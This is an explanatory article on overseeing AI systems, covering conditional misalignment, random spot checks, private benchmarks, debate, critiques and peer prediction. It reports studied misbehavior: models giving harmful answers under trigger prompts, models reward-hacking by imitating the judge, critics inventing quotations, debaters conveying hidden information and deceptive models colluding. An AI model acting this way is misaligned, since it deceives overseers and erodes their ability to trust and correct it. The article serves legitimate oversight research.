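A model trained with permission to misbehave may behave well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that instruction, the trained model usually behaved normally, but unlike the original GPT-4.1, it gave harmful answers when told that it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI".

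These models learned from a fixed set of examples, while models in reinforcement learning learn from their own attempts. To come closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. Harmless instructions no longer triggered misconduct. The original training instruction still triggered it in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the examples. The experiment still only approximates MacDiarmid's training.

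Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found a larger effect in a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it separately on five sets of harmful advice, each time with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. After training, 1.2 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when it was given no instruction, compared with 48.1 percent when the training instruction was restored. Some of the increase may come from the model obeying an instruction to be malicious, but less direct instructions, such as a request for unusual tips, also raised the rate.

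Developers can't test every possible instruction, so it would help to know which ones are dangerous. Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer, and measured how similar this activity was under each instruction to its activity during training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misconduct, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording and meaning. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. The measure could help developers choose which instructions to test, but Kwon and colleagues tried it on only two behaviors, in models from a single family.

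## Spot checks, hidden tests and help for the judge

Changes to training can make a score harder to game, but the overseer may still see only the score. An overseer who can judge some of the work thoroughly has other options. Checking a random sample costs much less than stationing inspectors with suppliers, as the Soviet army did, and it can reveal the quality of the work and discourage cheating.

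### How often to check

Suppose a producer gains *g* by cheating if nobody checks the work, and loses *L* if a check exposes the cheating, where honest work counts as zero. If the overseer checks a share *p* of the work at random, cheating brings an average of:

(1 − p) × g − p × L

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when:

p > g/(g + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the overseer has to check more than 10 percent of the work. If the loss is only 1, the overseer has to check more than half.

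The formula assumes that a check always finds the cheating. If a check finds only 80 percent of cases, the share of work that must be checked rises from 10 percent to 12.5 percent. If it finds fewer than one case in ten, even checking everything won't make cheating unprofitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 data controls and notices 80 percent of the faults in those 8. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three yearly audits.

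The auditor also needs a reason to keep checking. Suppose a check costs the auditor $1 and catching a cheat is worth $20. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 percent of the work is dishonest. If the government doubles the penalty for cheating, producers cheat less, the auditor stops checking, and cheating climbs back to 5 percent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" in a model where one AI system solves problems and another audits it. An overseer can avoid the paradox by committing to a fixed rate of checks. The paper also proposes secretly reviewing a random selection of the work that the auditor passed, to learn what the auditor misses.

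### What an AI system can lose

A factory manager who is caught could lose a bonus, a job or their freedom, and a model in training can lose reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point more than honest work when it goes unchecked, but 9 points less when a check exposes it. If the laboratory checks a tenth of the answers, the shortcut earns the same as honest work on average. If it checks more, the shortcut earns less and training makes it rarer, even if the model has no information about the checks.

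In practice, the size of the penalty is limited because training algorithms often rescale or cap rewards to keep learning stable. A cap that cuts the loss from 9 to 1 raises the necessary share of checks from 10 to 50 percent. Rare penalties also make the result depend on luck. If the laboratory checks a tenth of the answers, there is a 35 percent chance that the first ten uses of a shortcut all go undetected, and each of those uses makes the shortcut more common. As with the monitors in the previous experiments, a model can also learn from the penalties to use shortcuts that the check doesn't detect.

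After training, a developer can no longer deduct reward when a model cheats. The developer can still withdraw or retrain the model, but a threat or promise in a prompt is only more text for the model to read. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested such promises as part of an experiment with 240 runs, two models and 60 tasks, and found no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. The experiment measured success rather than cheating and was too small to rule out a modest effect.

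### What a sample reveals

Suppose experts thoroughly check 100 randomly chosen answers and find that 80 are sound. If *s* is the share of sound answers and *n* is the number of checks, the 95 percent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s)/n)

The margin of error here is 7.8 points, so the true share is probably between 72 and 88 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. Scale AI calculates margins the same way on its results page for the coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro*. With 730 problems, a score of 80 percent has a margin of about 3 points.

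A sample of this size gives little information about rare faults. If 3 percent of all answers were dangerous, 100 checks would have a 5 percent chance of finding none.

The margin also covers only the chance involved in which answers were sampled. If the experts miss a fifth of the faulty answers and find 20, then probably about 25 of the 100 were faulty. Checking more answers in the same way would not correct this undercount.

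Measuring quality and discouraging cheating require different amounts of checking. A hundred checks measure quality about equally well whether the model wrote 10,000 answers or a million, but they cover 1 percent of the answers in the first case and 0.01 percent in the second. To discourage cheating, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 99 times the gain from cheating undetected in the first case, and more than 9,999 times in the second.

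### Combining several checks

If one check catches half of all false claims, a second independent check catches half of those that remain, and a third catches half of what is left after that. Together they catch 87.5 percent. Su gives the general formula, in which each *s* is the share that one check catches:

1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃)

The formula fails if the checks tend to miss the same claims. Suppose half of the false claims are obvious and half are subtle, and each check catches 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones:

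| | Obvious claims | Subtle claims | All false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Three checks | 99.9% | 27.1% | 63.5% |

Each check still catches half of the false claims, but all three together catch only 63.5 percent. Optimization pressure makes this worse, because subtle false claims are still rewarded after obvious ones no longer are. If only subtle false claims remain, the three checks together catch 27 percent of them. If the checks all miss the same claims, the second and third add nothing.

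Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound work, and the overseer rejects anything that fails any of them, three independent checks lead to the rejection of 14 percent of sound work.

An overseer can measure how much the checks' blind spots overlap by planting known faults and recording which checks miss each one. The possibility of a planted fault also gives a human inspector a reason to stay attentive. But planted faults reveal only the blind spots that the overseer thought to test.

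### Private and renewed tests

In AI evaluation, a random check is usually a test that developers can't prepare for. A *private* test keeps its questions secret, and a *renewed* test regularly replaces them. Public benchmarks have failed partly because models had seen the answers, and secrecy should prevent that.

Models often score lower on private questions. SWE-bench Pro has a public set and a private set that uses code from start-ups. Scale Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 percent of the public tasks and 17.8 percent of the private ones. In October 2026, the AI vendor Morph listed a larger gap for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 61.5 percent on the public set and 51.5 percent on the private one.

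These gaps don't prove that the models had seen the public answers, because the private tasks come from different software and may be harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a *matched control*, a set of unreleased tasks that are as difficult as the public ones. The public score minus the score on the matched control is then the inflation. The paper cites a 2024 study that built such a set for a question-answering benchmark and tested 20 models. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions.

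Other benchmarks show no gap. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, found that 28 models answered 68.3 percent of its 30 public questions correctly and 72.0 percent of its 112 private ones. But its developers planned the benchmark only in July 2026, so the public questions had little time to enter training data. *GIM* (2026) compared public and private results for 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97, with no model doing unusually well on the public questions. A gap may therefore develop only after a benchmark has been public for some time, or in models whose developers don't filter its questions out of the training data.

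Filtering seems to vary widely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested how much of two public benchmarks had leaked into newly released models. In ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had leaked together with their solutions, compared with only 9 percent in DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked question as wrong. This is very strict, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also seen. With 96 percent of the questions leaked, a model that could solve every problem would still score no more than 4 percent, so a low score is better evidence that the benchmark can show little than that the model is bad.

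Rewording old questions takes little effort but doesn't reliably renew a test. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tried twenty ways of updating benchmarks on ten models. None that kept the meaning of the questions gave a significant improvement on every benchmark. A lower score on the reworded questions is also hard to interpret. On one benchmark, rewording alone changed the scores of models that had not been trained on the test by about 21 points.

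New questions are safer. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which keep adding recently published problems, but warns that a recent date doesn't guarantee that a question is new. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared each model's scores on competition problems from before and after its training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4 percent better on the older problems, perhaps because it had seen them in training or because they were easier. The researchers therefore based their main results on the 29 problems from 2025, a fifth of their collection. If they had marked those problems simply right or wrong, a score of 50 percent would have had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

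Private tests also become less useful with repeated use. Each time a developer learns a private score and keeps whatever change raised it, the developer fits the model a little more closely to the hidden questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that this happens even when everyone acts in good faith. A small private test gives noisier scores, so it measures the model less well, but developers also learn less from those scores about how to raise them. Outsiders can't check a private test for faulty questions the way OpenAI's engineers checked the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

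### Unannounced changes

An *unannounced* test is one that the producer doesn't recognize as a test, or that differs from the expected one in a way the producer doesn't know about. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports audits in which 23 percent of a coding agent's attempts mentioned hidden test requirements that nobody had given the agent. The previous version never did this. When the auditors changed the task to contradict those requirements, the agent kept following the original ones, which showed that it was relying on something it remembered rather than on the instructions.

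Unlike a private test, this method can reuse public questions. It stops working if developers train their models on the altered versions, and it catches a model that has memorized the old answer only if the model gives that answer instead of following the instructions. Testers can also mix test tasks with ordinary requests, but a model may detect a task that looks artificial.

### Debate between models

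Sampling and hidden tests require someone who can judge at least a few answers. For some work, such as a long research project, this is impractical. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* for such cases in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. The researchers hoped that pointing out an error would be easier than hiding it.

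Suppose a model gives a total for a million entries in a ledger. Its opponent disagrees, so the model has to give a total for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The model then splits that half, and so on. After 20 rounds the dispute is about one entry, which the judge can look up. If the original total was right, an opponent who objects will end up disputing a correct entry and lose.

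The same idea extends to much harder problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that debates of a manageable length could in theory settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but perhaps enormous time. This assumes that the debaters argue as well as possible and that the judge decides the last step correctly. The paper argues that research should focus on what models can learn through debate. A debate can also be harmful even if the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with a correct answer while using its choice of claims to convey something unrelated to the question.

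*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that debate helps in training. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the answer. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic, and in that role it got a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. Neither reward used the answer key, which the researchers kept for checking when the judge was wrong.

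| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the answer key, a gain of only 2 points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward rose. Less than a third of the way through that training, about 90 percent of answers contained text that imitated the judge or another participant. A laboratory without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is more useful than the 2-point gain alone would indicate.

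The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply partly offset this. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also tested only problems with a definite answer, where a false objection is easier to expose than in a dispute about a policy or an essay.

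### Human judges and panels

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers had written a true and a false statement for each question, so they knew which side was right. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy didn't improve.

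The starting figure is below 50 percent partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. The debate corrected some of these beliefs, but a reward based on one such judge would still be very unreliable, since a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when panels of people voted and the researchers weighted their votes.

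AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve a panel's accuracy. Shared blind spots could explain this, but the study didn't measure how often the judges made the same mistakes. Discussion could also spread errors. In panels of similar AI judges, those who were right but outnumbered changed their minds more often than those who were wrong and outnumbered. The reverse was true in panels with different kinds of judges.

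### A single critique

A full debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave weak AI judges programming problems and visual logic puzzles, along with a stronger model's answers. A critic said whether it agreed with each answer and why. The researchers could test the programs and compare the puzzle answers with a key.

The critic helped in three of the five model pairings, where the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the judge rejected few additional correct ones. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique, which takes much less compute than a debate.

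In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The judge also checked the work much less often once it had a critique to read, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence instead of a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues suggest relying on a critic only after testing whether it recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge will check what it says. With only five pairings, they can't tell whether these conditions matter in themselves or just reflect more capable models. They also didn't train the critic to win, and the critics in Kenton's experiment learned to mislead the judge during training.

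### Splitting a task into parts

An overseer who can't check a long piece of work as a whole may be able to check each part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyzes a person checking a model's reasoning in steps. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Even if each of 50 parts has just an independent 2 percent chance of containing an error that the checker misses, the whole has only a 36 percent chance of containing none.

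Random checking can reduce the work of verification. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent had to support its proposals with four types of claim that a risk manager could verify. When the manager carried out an audit, checking one claim at random worked about as well as checking all four. The paper attributes this to deterrence, since the agent couldn't know which claim the manager would check. But the simulation had only a few types of claim, each easy to verify separately.

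Many faults appear only when parts are combined, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts have 45 pairs, while 100 parts have 4,950. The coding agents that Zhao and colleagues tested wrote features that passed their own tests but failed when a user combined them. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in project size. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably remove the gap.

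Dividing an answer into steps may not help the judge. Kenton and colleagues told their model to write its solutions in short numbered steps, without a critic. Its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary answers and then fell rapidly. They suspect the format interfered with the model's mathematics.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* rewards an answer according to how well it helps predict what others will say, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is right. The reasoning is that people who honestly describe the same thing will tend to give related answers, while an invented answer is less useful for predicting the rest.

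Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first without seeing participant A's answer and then after reading it. A's score is:

log(probability after reading A) − log(probability before)

If A's answer raises the probability from 20 to 40 percent, A scores 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10 percent, A scores −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of participants. If they all start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely, nobody can gain on average by lying while the others are honest.

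In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to give deceptive answers. They used an answer key only to measure the results. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had just 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. Peer prediction recognized deception better when the expert was much weaker than the participants, perhaps because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on what it reads. With a larger expert, the scores could be misleading. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter expert tended to score correct answers lower than wrong ones.

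The method fails if enough participants collude. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four in which one, two or three members were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest members scored higher when they were in the majority, but deceptive members scored higher when they made up half the group or more. The method resisted collusion better with a much smaller expert. The guarantee covers only one participant changing its answer while the others stay honest, so it doesn't rule out collusion.

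Participants can also agree on something false without colluding. If several models learned the same misconception from the same websites, repeating it helps predict what the others will say. That may be one reason the method worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several models on a small set of questions with known answers, so peer prediction still works best when the overseer can check some of the answers.
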